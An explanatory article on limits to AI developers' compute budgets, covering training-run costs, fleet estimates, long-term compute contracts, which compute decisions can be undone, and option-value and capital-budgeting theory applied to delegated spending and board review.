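# Limits on an AI developer's compute and training-run budgets

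## What a developer's compute budget contains and what can be limited

Limits on an AI developer's compute are rules or conditions that restrict how much computing power ("compute") a company can hold, spend or put to one purpose as it builds and runs AI models. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, its biggest expense, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs*. Each quarter, managers at such a company divide its compute among training new models, experiments, safety research and serving customers, and a limit narrows their options. The company's board or a legislature may set a limit, or a supplier may impose one unintentionally when it has no more chips to rent out.

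### Compute, FLOP and training runs

Developers train and run their models on many specialised processors, called AI chips or GPUs. The size of a job is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each an addition or multiplication of two numbers. Nvidia's H100, which most analysts use as a benchmark, has a theoretical peak of about 989 trillion FLOP per second in the 16-bit number format common in training. Real jobs reach only a fraction of that speed, called utilisation, because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another.

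A training run is one continuous job that produces or improves a model. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage, in which the model learns from a broad body of data. In reinforcement learning (RL) training, which comes later, the model attempts tasks and is rewarded according to how well it does them. Inference means running a finished model, whether for customers or for the company's own staff. RL training also involves a lot of inference, because the model has to produce its attempts before they can be scored, and this lowers utilisation.

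Two researchers at the research organisation Epoch AI, Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use a simple formula to turn the size of a run into money:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

They assume a utilisation of 15 to 35 per cent for pretraining and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. At 25 per cent utilisation and $2 per chip-hour, a run of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is within Epoch's estimated range for OpenAI's GPT-4o, would need about 34 million chip-hours and cost about $67 million. It would take 70 days on 20,000 chips. At 10 per cent utilisation, which is plausible for RL training, the same number of FLOP would cost about $169 million. A dollar budget and a FLOP budget can therefore allow quite different amounts of work.

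### How the compute divides

The fullest public breakdown of a developer's compute spending is for OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI estimated that the company spent about $5 billion on R&D compute (experiments and training) and about $2 billion on inference. The figures are based on press reports about documents OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so they include a projection for the last quarter. The reports listed $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research compute, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch assumed two years and doubled the research cost to $2 billion. It combined training and research because nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company separates them. The inference figure presumably omits what Microsoft spent on running OpenAI's models in its own products.

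Epoch then estimated how much of the $5 billion went to final training runs, the runs that directly produced the models OpenAI released. For GPT-4.5, it used the likely cluster size (40,000 to 100,000 H100s), the length of the run (90 to 165 days) and the rental price. For the other models, it started from estimates of FLOP. The total was roughly $500 million, or 9.6 per cent of R&D compute spending by Denain and Wu's estimate. The rest went to running experiments at various scales, generating synthetic training data, testing ideas before a large run, and training models that OpenAI never released.

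Because one company in one year is limited evidence, Denain and Wu also examined two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their R&D compute spending when they went public in Hong Kong in January 2026. Final runs took an estimated 22.6 per cent of that spending at MiniMax and 12.3 per cent at Z.ai. The MiniMax figure depends heavily on the cost of one video model, Hailuo 02, which Denain and Wu could only estimate at between $5 million and $51 million. All three companies' ratios measure spending, and experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so the final runs' share of FLOP is probably somewhat higher. Even with generous allowance for these errors, most R&D compute at all three companies went to something other than the final runs for named models.

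The division between research and serving customers is less stable. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that by 2025 OpenAI's compute was split roughly evenly between R&D and inference. Anthropic has instead shifted its compute spending away from serving customers. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that serving customers took up to 44 per cent of that spending in the first half of 2025 and at most 27 per cent a year later. By then at least 66 per cent went to training, research and the company's internal use of Claude, and up to 7 per cent to free public access. The last two figures are the outlet's own estimates.

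The boundaries between these categories are unclear. Anthropic's internal use of Claude is inference, but the company accounts for it as R&D. Generating synthetic data is inference too. R&D compute is also much narrower than R&D expense, which includes salaries and data. TechSpot reported that OpenAI's R&D expense in 2025 was $19.18 billion, of which Epoch attributes about $8 billion to compute. A rule that fixes a percentage for "research" would have to specify what counts as research, and whether the percentage applies to compute or expense, before anyone could check compliance.

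### How large the fleets are

Developers use chips of different makes and generations, so analysts convert mixed fleets into H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) divides each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of the H100, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 has about 2.3 times the H100's peak rate, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The unit measures theoretical capacity and does not account for utilisation.

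Epoch's estimates for the end of 2025, published in September 2026, are as follows. The last column shows the main evidence behind each.

| Developer | Median, H100-equivalents | 90% interval | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | OpenAI's own figure of 1.9 gigawatts |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Google's chips, times a rough share for DeepMind |
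| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | An OpenAI memo crediting Anthropic with 1.4 gigawatts |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Meta's chips, times a rough share for the lab |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | Disclosures about its Memphis data centres |

Some of these numbers are much more reliable than others. For OpenAI, a separate estimate based on its cloud spending gives nearly the same result, 1.64 million, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). The same document gives 635,000 for SpaceXAI, slightly above the launch figure. For Anthropic, the main source is a competitor writing to its own investors. For Google and Meta, Epoch knows the parent company's stock of chips fairly well but has to guess how many the AI lab receives, since Google rents out chips to other firms and Meta needs many of its own to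 recommend posts and advertisements.

The table's figures also go out of date quickly. OpenAI's fleet roughly quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025, and its president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times the 2025 figure. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than in the first two quarters combined, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. A ceiling that seemed high for a company at the end of 2025 could have been far too low for its plans a year later.

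### Four things a limit can apply to

A limit can apply to the chips a developer holds, the compute it uses in a period, the size of a single training run, or the share of compute it gives to one purpose.

The number of chips a developer holds at a given time is a stock. The count has to include rented chips because, as Epoch AI notes, OpenAI and Anthropic own little of the hardware they use. It is less clear whether to include chips that a cloud company uses to run the developer's models for the cloud company's customers. The developer may earn revenue from these chips without being able to move them to research. According to Epoch's documentation, the choice changes the estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic by 10 to 25 per cent. A limit on chips held does not restrict how the developer uses them. Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", so the same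 chips can serve customers one week and train a model the next.

Compute used in a period is a flow, equal to the number of chips multiplied by hours and utilisation. A company can state a limit on this flow in FLOP, chip-hours or dollars, and can apply it to all of its compute use or only to training.

A training-run cap sets a maximum size for one run, in FLOP. Denain and Wu observe that when people discuss compute thresholds, including those in law, they often mean the final training run. Final training runs made up a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024. A cap on them would have restrained the other nine tenths only indirectly, by making it pointless to prepare for a run above the cap.

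A rule that sets shares, such as at most 40 per cent of compute for training or at least 10 per cent for safety research, constrains how a developer divides its compute but does not limit the total.

These four quantities can change by different amounts, as a hypothetical case shows. Suppose a developer has a million H100s. At 30 per cent utilisation, each chip performs about 2.3 × 10²¹ FLOP in a 90-day quarter. The developer faces four limits and is considering either eight medium-sized runs or one large run for the quarter.

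| Limit | Level | Eight runs of 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP | One run of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips held | 1.2 million | 1 million, within | 1 million, within |
| Training compute in the quarter | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 7.2 × 10²⁶, exceeds | 3 × 10²⁶, within |
| Size of one run | 10²⁶ FLOP | 9 × 10²⁵, within | 3 × 10²⁶, exceeds |
| Share of the fleet in training | 40% | 31%, within | 13%, within |

The eight runs stay within the training-run cap but exceed the quarterly limit by 44 per cent. The single run is well within the quarterly limit but is three times the permitted size. Neither plan comes near the limits on chips or on share. If the fleet then quadrupled in a year, as OpenAI's did, the developer could train with four times the compute of the eight runs and still report a share of 31 per cent. The right limit depends on the worry behind it. The size of a run matters to someone who fears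 a sudden jump in one model's ability, while the quarterly total matters more to someone who fears fast progress through many experiments.

Three further terms describe how a company could administer limits like these. A compute envelope is a fixed amount or share of compute that may go to a stated purpose in a stated period, such as the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for training in the example. Under delegated execution, those who set the envelope let others, who may be research managers or AI systems, choose the runs within it. A review board, which can be internal or external, checks the spending at set intervals or after set events and can change, stop or renew the envelope. In the example, the research managers could have chosen five runs of 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP without asking anyone, but they would have had to go back to the board for a sixth because it would have exceeded the envelope.

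### Internal and external limits

Internal limits come from a company's management, board of directors or published policies. They can be detailed, because the people who write them know what each job on the cluster is for. Outsiders usually see little of them. Tom's Hardware found that Anthropic does not disclose how it decides the split between training, research and serving. An internal limit also depends on people who can usually lift it. At Anthropic, much of that power lies with the founders. Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* describes a planned structure in which a majority vote of the seven co-founders directs 50.1 per cent of the voting power over key corporate matters, including the election of some directors. Ordinary shareholders would have little means of forcing a tighter or looser compute budget.

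External limits on a developer may be deliberate, such as those set by laws or outside reviewers. Limits from cloud suppliers, lenders and the electricity supply are mostly a side effect of capacity or caution, and they don't indicate whether a particular run is safe.

Suppliers have the most direct control over a developer's compute, because a developer that rents its chips, often under contracts of several years, can use only what others deliver. OpenAI depends mainly on Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic has depended mainly on Amazon and Google. Shortage is already a constraint, and Anthropic states in its prospectus that customer demand exceeds its compute. But suppliers have mixed motives. Amazon and Google invest in Anthropic, and along with Microsoft they sell it compute, resell Claude and compete with it. In May 2026 Anthropic also agreed to pay SpaceX, the parent of a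 rival lab, $1.25 billion a month for the whole of one Memphis data centre and part of another. If one supplier turned a developer away, another might well sell to it.

Lenders matter because the planned data centres cost more than the developers earn. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) uses Anthropic as its test case and concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth.

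The electricity available to a site loosely limits the chips it can run. OpenAI's power capacity tripled in each of 2024 and 2025, from 0.2 to 0.6 to 1.9 gigawatts. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the company's computing power grew about fourfold each year. Compute grew faster than power because newer chips do more work per watt, so a limit written in gigawatts would still have let OpenAI increase its compute by replacing old hardware.

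## Which compute decisions can be undone

A developer that reverses a decision about compute usually loses money on chips it no longer wants or work it has thrown away. Economists call money that cannot be recovered a sunk cost. Some decisions also have effects that continue after the developer reverses them. For example, a thief may still have a copy of the model, or rivals may have learnt how to build one. Sunk costs fall mainly on the company, its investors and its lenders, who can estimate the most they could lose. Lasting effects are much harder to estimate and can harm people who had no part in the decision.

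The main decisions follow a rough order. A developer contracts for chips, starts a training run, finishes it and uses the new model internally. It may then sell access to the model or publish its weights, the numbers learnt in training that are needed to run it.

### Signing a compute contract

A developer has to order chips long before it knows exactly what it will use them for. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026 that building or reserving a data centre takes a year or two. His company can take back little of what it has ordered. According to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*, a confidential version of Anthropic's prospectus put its planned spending with six partners at $518 billion or more over a decade. About 80 per cent of that was non-cancelable or payable regardless of usage. The main terms were:

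| Partner | Amount | Period | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom (equipment leases) | About $161.2 billion | Not stated | Only if one side defaults |
| Google | At least $111.1 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | None through lower use: Anthropic pays any shortfall |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Only for a material breach by Amazon; Anthropic pays any shortfall |
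| Microsoft | $31.4 billion | November 2026 to May 2033 | Only for a material breach that Microsoft fails to cure |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $84.5 billion | Through 2029 | Largely cancelable at 90 days' notice |

The Broadcom, Google, Amazon and Microsoft agreements add up to about $414 billion, which accounts for the 80 per cent. Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b* explains how the shortfall clause works. If Anthropic bought only $80 billion of services from Amazon by April 2036, it would still owe the other $30 billion, so cancelling a training run would not reduce the total it has to pay Amazon.

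A later filing, which covers a longer period, gives a larger total. As of 10 November 2026, Anthropic had $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, with $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027 (Observer, *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey*, 2026). Half of the total, $451.6 billion, is due before the end of 2030 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045*, 2026). Conditions or termination rights apply to $213.8 billion of a slightly earlier total, or about a quarter (Radar Digital, *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments*, 2026). Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter was $17.0 billion (Rijo, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, 2026). At that rate it would take in $68 billion a year, slightly less than the $70.7 billion due in the year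 to September 2027.

OpenAI's public spending figures are forecasts, and they have changed a lot. The company once spoke of more than $1.4 trillion in infrastructure commitments over the coming years. By February 2026 it was telling investors that it planned to spend about $600 billion by 2030 (Free Malaysia Today, 2026). *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026) reports that a company presentation in July raised the figure to $856 billion. The same forecasts show OpenAI using up $278 billion in cash between 2026 and 2030 (CNA, *OpenAI forecasts cash burn near $280 billion by 2030, FT reports*, 2026). Managers can revise a forecast by hundreds of billions of dollars within months, but they lose most of that freedom once they have signed contracts like Anthropic's.

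A developer can recover some of the money it spent on chips by selling or leasing them to another user, and how much it recovers depends on what else the chips can do. The OECD's guidance on cost-benefit analysis describes "dedicated" investment as equipment, such as a fishing fleet, that has one specific use and that the owner cannot readily convert. Nvidia's chips suit many buyers. A credit analyst cited in UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* considers Google's TPUs harder to lease again because fewer users have software for them. SpaceX's deal to rent its Memphis capacity to Anthropic shows that even a rival may take spare chips while compute is scarce. But if a law stopped large runs everywhere, many developers would offer chips at once and the price would presumably fall.

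Amodei described the size of a compute order as a bet on revenue. Anthropic began 2026 with revenue of about $10 billion a year, after growing roughly tenfold annually. If that growth continued, revenue would reach $1 trillion a year at the end of 2027, and the company could in theory order compute to match. But he told Patel that if it ordered $1 trillion a year of compute and revenue came to $800 billion, nothing could save it from bankruptcy. The same would happen if revenue grew fivefold a year instead of tenfold. He was more confident about when very capable models would arrive than about how soon customers would pay for them. Ma (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution*, reports that he therefore accepts the risk of having too little compute to meet demand. His argument for a smaller order is about solvency rather than the safety of any particular run.

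### Starting and finishing a run

The share of a training run's cost that a developer can still save by stopping falls from almost all on the first day to none on the last. The 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP run costed earlier would take 70 days on 20,000 chips and cost about $67 million. A developer that stopped it after 35 days would have spent about $34 million and could use the chips for other work for the remaining five weeks. Even the $34 million might not be wasted, because developers save copies of a model during training, called checkpoints, and can resume from the last one or use it for something else.

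However, OpenAI's spending in 2024 showed that developers spend much of the money for a new model before its final training run begins. A board that first reviews a project just before the final run can save the cost of that run, but it is too late to control the experiments that led up to it.

A training run creates lasting risks before it ends. Each checkpoint is a working model, so a thief doesn't have to wait for the final version. If the developer then cancels the run and deletes its own copies, the stolen copy still works. Stolen weights become somewhat less important as newer models overtake them, but they keep their abilities. In RL training, a model that can use a browser or run code might also damage systems outside the company if its containment fails.

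A developer can leave a finished model unused, but it loses everything it spent on training. It has a strong financial incentive to use the model, because that money is already spent and serving the model costs little by comparison. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic took in $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent $2.38 billion on serving paying customers. A review held after the training run therefore happens when holding the model back looks most expensive to the company.

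### Using a model and releasing its weights

An administrator can stop internal use of a model within minutes by withdrawing staff access, but it is hard to reverse the effects of that use completely. The model may already have written code for the company's other systems, generated training data for a successor or suggested experiments whose results the staff now know. A developer that finds a serious fault in the model has to trace and check all of this work, which is practical only if someone kept records from the start.

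Selling access to a model over the internet spreads the results further, because customers keep its outputs and may train their own models on them. The developer still controls the weights, so it can restrict the service, correct the model or withdraw it.

After a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer control the copies that others have downloaded. A new licence binds only people who choose to obey it, and anyone with enough skill and compute can train a copy further to remove its safeguards. Knowledge of which methods work also spreads at every stage, through papers and through staff who change jobs, and nobody can take it back.

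### The value of waiting to learn

In the 1970s, environmental economists worked out how to decide under uncertainty when a choice can't be reversed. Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) and Claude Henry's *Investment Decisions under Uncertainty* (1974) studied development that permanently changes a natural area. Both found that preserving the area has extra value if people will learn more about the benefits later. Fisher's *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (1997) sets out the reasoning with two periods. In each period, an owner can preserve a tract of land (0) or develop it (1), and development in the first period is permanent. Let B₂ be the benefit in the second period, θ whatever the owner does not yet know about it, and E an average over the possible values of θ.

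An owner who preserves the land, learns θ and then chooses can expect a second-period benefit of

E[max{B₂(0, θ), B₂(1, θ)}]

If nothing new will come to light, the owner can do no better than pick the option with the higher average:

max{E[B₂(0, θ)], E[B₂(1, θ)]}

The first quantity is never smaller than the second, because an informed owner can pick the better option in each case. The difference is the option value of preserving the land, often called quasi-option value. It does not depend on the owner being averse to risk.

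Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied the same idea to business in *Investment Under Uncertainty* (1994). In their simplest model, a firm can pay a sunk cost to build a factory. The price of the factory's product will rise or fall next period and then stay at its new level. A conventional appraisal recommends building if the expected return exceeds the cost. Dixit and Pindyck also consider waiting one period to see the price before deciding. The firm should build now only if that is worth more than waiting, after discounting for the delay.

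Fisher showed that the two theories rest on the same formula, and pointed out that in both, postponing has value only because the decision-maker learns something in the meantime. Delaying a training run by six months has no option value if nobody tests anything or gains new evidence during the delay. The theory also works best for yes-or-no choices. A developer can usually choose the size of its run as well, and the prospect of learning more does not always favour a smaller one.

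### A worked example

Suppose a training run costs 100. With probability 0.9 it produces a good model worth 200. Otherwise it returns nothing and does lasting harm of 150. Starting now is worth

0.9 × 200 − 100 − 0.1 × 150 = 65

The developer could first hold a trial, perhaps a smaller run with careful tests, at a cost of 15 including the delay. If the trial always detects the bad case, the developer goes ahead only when the model will be good:

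0.9 × (200 − 100) − 15 = 75

The trial is therefore worth holding, by a margin of 10. If it detects only a fraction d of the bad cases and never rejects a good run, its value is 50 + 25d, which exceeds 65 only when d is above 0.6.

| Plan | Harm is lasting | Harm can be undone at no cost |
|---|---|---|
| Start now | 65 | 80 |
| Trial that detects every bad case | 75 | 75 |
| Trial that detects 60% of bad cases | 65 | 71 |

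When the harm is lasting, a perfect trial is worth 25 before subtracting its cost: 10 from not paying for a run that would fail and 15 from avoiding the harm. If the developer could undo the harm at no cost, the trial would be worth only 10, and paying 15 for it would be a waste. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, distinguishes the value of learning, given that one waits, from the net value of waiting. Here the value of learning, which is Arrow and Fisher's quantity, is 25. The net value of waiting, which is Dixit and Pindyck's, is 10 after subtracting the trial's cost of 15.

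The result is sensitive to both the trial's errors and the probability of the bad case. Even a trial that caught every bad case would be worse than starting now if it also rejected more than about one good run in nine. With these figures, a perfect trial is worth holding only if the chance of the bad case is above 6 per cent. If the harm were a hundred times larger, a chance of one in a thousand would justify the trial. Nobody can measure such small probabilities for a new model, so a developer and its critics could agree on every step of the calculation and still reach opposite conclusions.

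They may also disagree about whose losses to count. If the harm of 150 falls entirely on outsiders and the developer ignores it, the developer values starting now at 80 and the trial at 75, the same as if the harm could be undone without loss. It would then correctly conclude that skipping the trial is better for itself, even though the trial is worthwhile for everyone taken together.

### When delay cannot be undone either

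The example treats delay as part of a fixed cost of 15. Opponents of mandatory delay would dispute that, because a developer cannot recover the weeks its chips sat idle and may never regain a lead over its rivals.

*Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities* (Kolstad, 1996) analyses a similar conflict in climate policy. Greenhouse gases accumulate and are hard to remove, which is a reason to emit less while people are still learning how much damage they do. But money spent on equipment for cutting emissions cannot be recovered, which is a reason to buy less of it in case it proves unnecessary. For a training run, possible theft or misuse of the model is a reason to hold back, while avoiding idle chips and lost time is a reason to go ahead. The right choice depends on how large each loss is and how long it lasts. A compute contract does not involve this conflict, because a smaller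 order reduces both the money at risk and the later pressure to train.

Amodei's account of the business explains this pressure. A company first decides how much compute to buy, he told Patel, and customer demand then largely determines how much is left for training. In his example, which he stressed did not describe Anthropic, a company spends $100 billion a year on compute. Half of the compute serves customers and brings in $150 billion, and the other half trains models, so the company makes a profit of $50 billion. If customers needed only $30 billion of compute, revenue at the same ratio would be $90 billion. The company would lose $10 billion and have $70 billion of compute left for training. Amodei thought that returns to training diminish at such levels of spending, but training a better model could still seem preferable to paying for idle chips.

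Suppose, in the example, that 80 of the run's cost of 100 is rent on chips that the developer must pay for anyway and cannot use for anything else. Rejecting a bad run then saves only 20. A perfect trial is worth 67, compared with 65 for starting now, and a trial has to detect about 88 per cent of bad cases to break even, up from 60 per cent. If the developer can cover the rent by using the chips to serve customers, the original figures hold. That is closer to Anthropic's position in 2026, since it runs its compute as one shared pool and has more demand than it can serve. However, Tom's Hardware reports the company's warning that new hardware may arrive before the revenue to pay for it.

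Some of Anthropic's financing also depends on growth. Amazon has agreed to lend it up to $15 billion in instalments tied to its progress towards set levels of computing capacity, according to Mint. Under a separate deal, Anthropic can cover some of its lease payments to Broadcom with notes at 9 per cent interest, and UA.News reports that the rate rises to 13 per cent if revenue fails to meet agreed conditions. A limit that slowed new capacity or sales could therefore make borrowing harder.

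Anthropic could afford a short delay despite these costs. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit on 30 September 2026. The payments due over the following year average about $18 billion a quarter, and stopping large training runs would idle only some of the chips they pay for.

A lost lead is harder to value. Patel guessed in the interview that a leading lab that stopped training would keep its profit margins for only about two months. The company loses more than society does, because customers who leave for a rival still get a good model. Society loses more if the rival is less careful, and in that case a delay by one developer may do little to prevent the harm. The lost lead is a much weaker objection to a limit that applies to every leading developer at the same time.

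### Where an approval should sit

A board has to approve spending commitments before the company signs them. If it reviews spending every quarter, it can end a contract that requires 90 days' notice, but it can do almost nothing about a minimum payment that runs to 2036. Before approving a long contract, directors would need to know how much of it the company can cancel and how the company would use the chips if large training runs had to stop. If the chips would have no other use, signing the contract partly decides in advance whether the company will stop training for safety reasons.

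Starting an ordinary run needs less scrutiny, since stopping it halfway saves half the cost. Research managers could approve such runs themselves within a compute budget, as long as someone has the authority to stop a run at a checkpoint. But protection against theft has to be in place before the first checkpoint worth stealing, and someone independent of the project should check a model's containment before RL training gives it access to outside systems.

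Wide internal use of a model needs separate approval, because deciding to train the model does not settle whether its output should go into other systems. A developer can start with a small group of users and keep a record of what the model produces, so that withdrawing access remains an effective remedy.

Publishing the weights requires the strongest evidence beforehand, because the developer cannot recall them later. An unusually good way to gather that evidence is to sell access to the model for some months while keeping the weights, and watch how people misuse it. The developer earns revenue during the delay and can still publish afterwards.

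## Fixed budgets, delegated spending and periodic review

Research managers who approve their own training runs know more about those runs than the directors above them, and they usually want more compute. Economists have long studied the same problem in ordinary companies, where a head office divides money among divisions. Division managers know their projects best, but many also enjoy running large ones. Malenko (2018), in *Optimal Dynamic Capital Budgeting*, cites a survey in which more than 70 per cent of finance chiefs believed that division managers knew more about their businesses than headquarters did. He also cites an older survey, which found that fewer than 20 per cent of projects at a typical Fortune 500 company began at the central office.

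Head offices commonly fix a division's budget and let the division choose its projects. An AI developer's board of directors could do the same with compute.

### Why an overseer leaves the choice to others

Much of this work starts from Bengt Holmström's *On The Theory of Delegation*. In his model, an overseer permits a range of decisions and lets a better-informed person choose among them. A wider range lets that person use more of their knowledge, but it also gives them more room to act on preferences the overseer does not share.

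To see how the overseer would set the range, suppose the right amount of training compute for a quarter is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10 units, where one unit is 10²⁶ FLOP. Only the research manager learns the right amount, and he or she always wants 2 units more. The overseer scores each error by its square, so an error of 4 units is four times as bad as an error of 2.

| Rule | What the manager does | Average squared error |
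|---|---|---|
| Use exactly 5 units | Uses 5 | 8.3 |
| No limit | Uses 2 units too many | 4.0 |
| Use at most 8 units | Uses 2 units too many, but never more than 8 | 2.9 |

Eight is the best limit in this case because it restricts the manager only when the right amount is above 6, and the right amount averages 8 in those cases. If the manager always wanted 5 units too many, the best limit would be 5, and the manager would use all of it every quarter. The overseer would then gain nothing from the manager's knowledge and could get the same result by fixing the amount at 5 units.

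The scoring rule treats allowing one unit too many as no worse than allowing one too few. An overseer who fears a dangerous model more than a missed product would set a lower limit.

Investigating projects also takes time and money. Harris and Raviv (1998), in *Capital Budgeting and Delegation*, treat delegation as a way to avoid some of this work, and in their model a senior manager delegates more when investigations are more expensive. A board could hardly study each of several hundred small experiments, so it would leave those to the research managers. But Harris and Raviv assume that the junior manager's preferences are similar, though not identical, to the senior manager's. A company that lets AI systems choose the runs needs separate evidence that this is true of them.

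### A limit that the manager can ask to raise

A fixed limit is too low whenever an unusually good project comes along. In *The Capital Budgeting Process*, Harris and Raviv (1996) study a procedure that deals with this problem. Headquarters gives a division a spending limit, and the manager can either spend up to it without further explanation or ask for more and risk an audit. Harris and Raviv show that the manager's private information and interests can lead a company to invest too little when capital is productive and too much when it is not.

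To see why, suppose the right research budget is 3 units of compute in an ordinary quarter and 6 in an exceptional one. Only the manager knows which kind of quarter it is, and the manager wants as much compute as possible. The board sets a limit of 3 and grants requests for 6, but it audits a fraction p of them. An audit always reveals which kind of quarter it is, and a manager caught asking for 6 in an ordinary quarter gets only 1.

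In an ordinary quarter, an honest manager receives 3 units. A dishonest one can expect

6 × (1 − p) + 1 × p = 6 − 5p

The manager does at least as well by being honest when p is 0.6 or more, so the board has to audit at least 60 per cent of requests. It can audit fewer by raising the ordinary limit or by granting less to requests it does not audit. An honest manager still gets the full 6 when audited.

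| Ordinary limit | Grant without an audit | Share of requests the board must audit |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 60% |
| 3 | 4.5 | 43% |
| 4 | 6 | 40% |
| 4 | 4.5 | 14% |

Each way of reducing audits misallocates some compute. With a grant of 4.5, good research sometimes gets too little. With an ordinary limit of 4, the manager gets one unit too many in every ordinary quarter. These are Harris and Raviv's underinvestment and overinvestment.

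The penalty also matters, because if managers caught lying by the auditors still received the ordinary 3 units, they would risk nothing by lying, and the board would have to audit every request. Penalties may be hard to apply at an AI developer, because a research manager can sincerely believe that a project deserves twice the compute and be wrong. Auditors can check a run's size and purpose, but they can't measure the value of its results in advance, and establishing that the model will be safe would be even harder.

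### A budget that refills

Harris and Raviv's 1996 model covers one project and one decision, whereas a research manager comes back with new projects month after month. Malenko extends the model to that situation. Projects arrive at random, and only the manager sees them. A project of quality θ that receives k of capital produces V(k, θ), so headquarters gains

V(k, θ) − k

Headquarters wants to add capital until the last dollar brings in one dollar. The manager gets a private benefit of γk from a project with capital k, where γ is between 0 and 1, and so would always like to spend more. Headquarters can discover a project's true quality only by paying for an audit.

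Malenko finds that, under certain conditions, headquarters does best by giving the manager a spending account that refills over time and setting a size threshold for projects. The manager pays for projects below the threshold from the account without asking anyone. Headquarters audits any project above the threshold, even when the account holds enough money to cover it, and pays for all of it if the manager's claim is true.

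The account discourages the manager from exaggerating a project's value, because money spent today is unavailable for a better project next month. Headquarters refills the account at a rate that matches how strongly the manager prefers spending now to spending later. When headquarters audits a project, it does not deduct the project's cost from the account, because the audit has already exposed any exaggeration. Headquarters audits only projects above a threshold, because an audit costs the same whatever the project's size, while a large withdrawal disrupts the manager's later investments more than a small one does.

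Malenko's arrangement contains a budget, delegated spending and outside checks, but he designed it for a company that wants to invest profitably. A board concerned with safety would have to change it in several ways. For example, if the board wanted to limit the total used, it would have to deduct the large runs it approves from the manager's account. Suppose the account holds 5 units a quarter and any run above 1 unit needs the board's approval. The manager can use 4.5 units on five runs of 0.9 units each. If the board also approves a run of 3 units without deducting it from the account, the company uses 7.5 units that quarter, 50% more than the account allows.

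Malenko also assumes that headquarters must approve or reject each project as a whole. With checkpoints, a manager could present a 3-unit training run as four separate jobs of 0.75 units each. The threshold would work only if the board counted all training of the same model together.

In an extension of the model, headquarters can observe how projects turn out, and the account refills according to the manager's performance. This makes sense if performance means profit. At an AI developer, the same rule could give the most compute to the team that had just produced the most capable model, whose next run might most need checking.

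### When the board always grants more

The Hungarian economist János Kornai studied firms that could overspend because somebody else would pay. *The Soft Budget Constraint* (Kornai, 1986) describes a budget as softer the more its holder expects outside help to cover any excess. That help typically comes from the state, through subsidies, tax exemptions or easy credit. A firm with a soft budget gives less attention to prices and becomes less efficient.

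A compute budget can fail to limit spending even when the board makes a sensible decision each time. Suppose a run would cost 100 and produce a model worth 70. The board would reject it if asked in advance. Instead, the manager spends 60 from the existing budget to start the run, then asks for the remaining 40. By then the 60 is gone, and the board must choose between spending 40 to get a model worth 70 and getting almost nothing. It approves the 40, and the manager learns to get more compute by starting runs that the existing budget can't finish.

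A board could prevent this by requiring managers to set aside the full expected cost of a run before they start it. Runs sometimes cost more than expected, so a strict rule would occasionally stop a good one near the end. Some flexibility is probably safe. Kornai later argued in *Soft budget constraint* that single rescues do not by themselves create the problem. His earlier definition depends on how likely the manager thinks the next rescue is.

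Take-or-pay contracts make it harder to firmly refuse requests to exceed a compute budget when the chips would otherwise sit idle, because the developer pays for them either way. If customers are waiting for the same chips, someone inside the company will object to the overspending.

### Limiting the quantity or charging a price

A company could also charge its research teams for compute and let them decide how much to buy with a fixed sum of money. Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) compares setting prices with setting quotas in any large organisation that wants to control an activity. Choosing the right price takes as much information as choosing the right quota, and if the centre knew all the costs and benefits, it could reach the same result either way. When the centre is uncertain, a quota fixes the amount but may leave valuable work undone, while a price lets people respond to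 what they know but leaves the amount uncertain.

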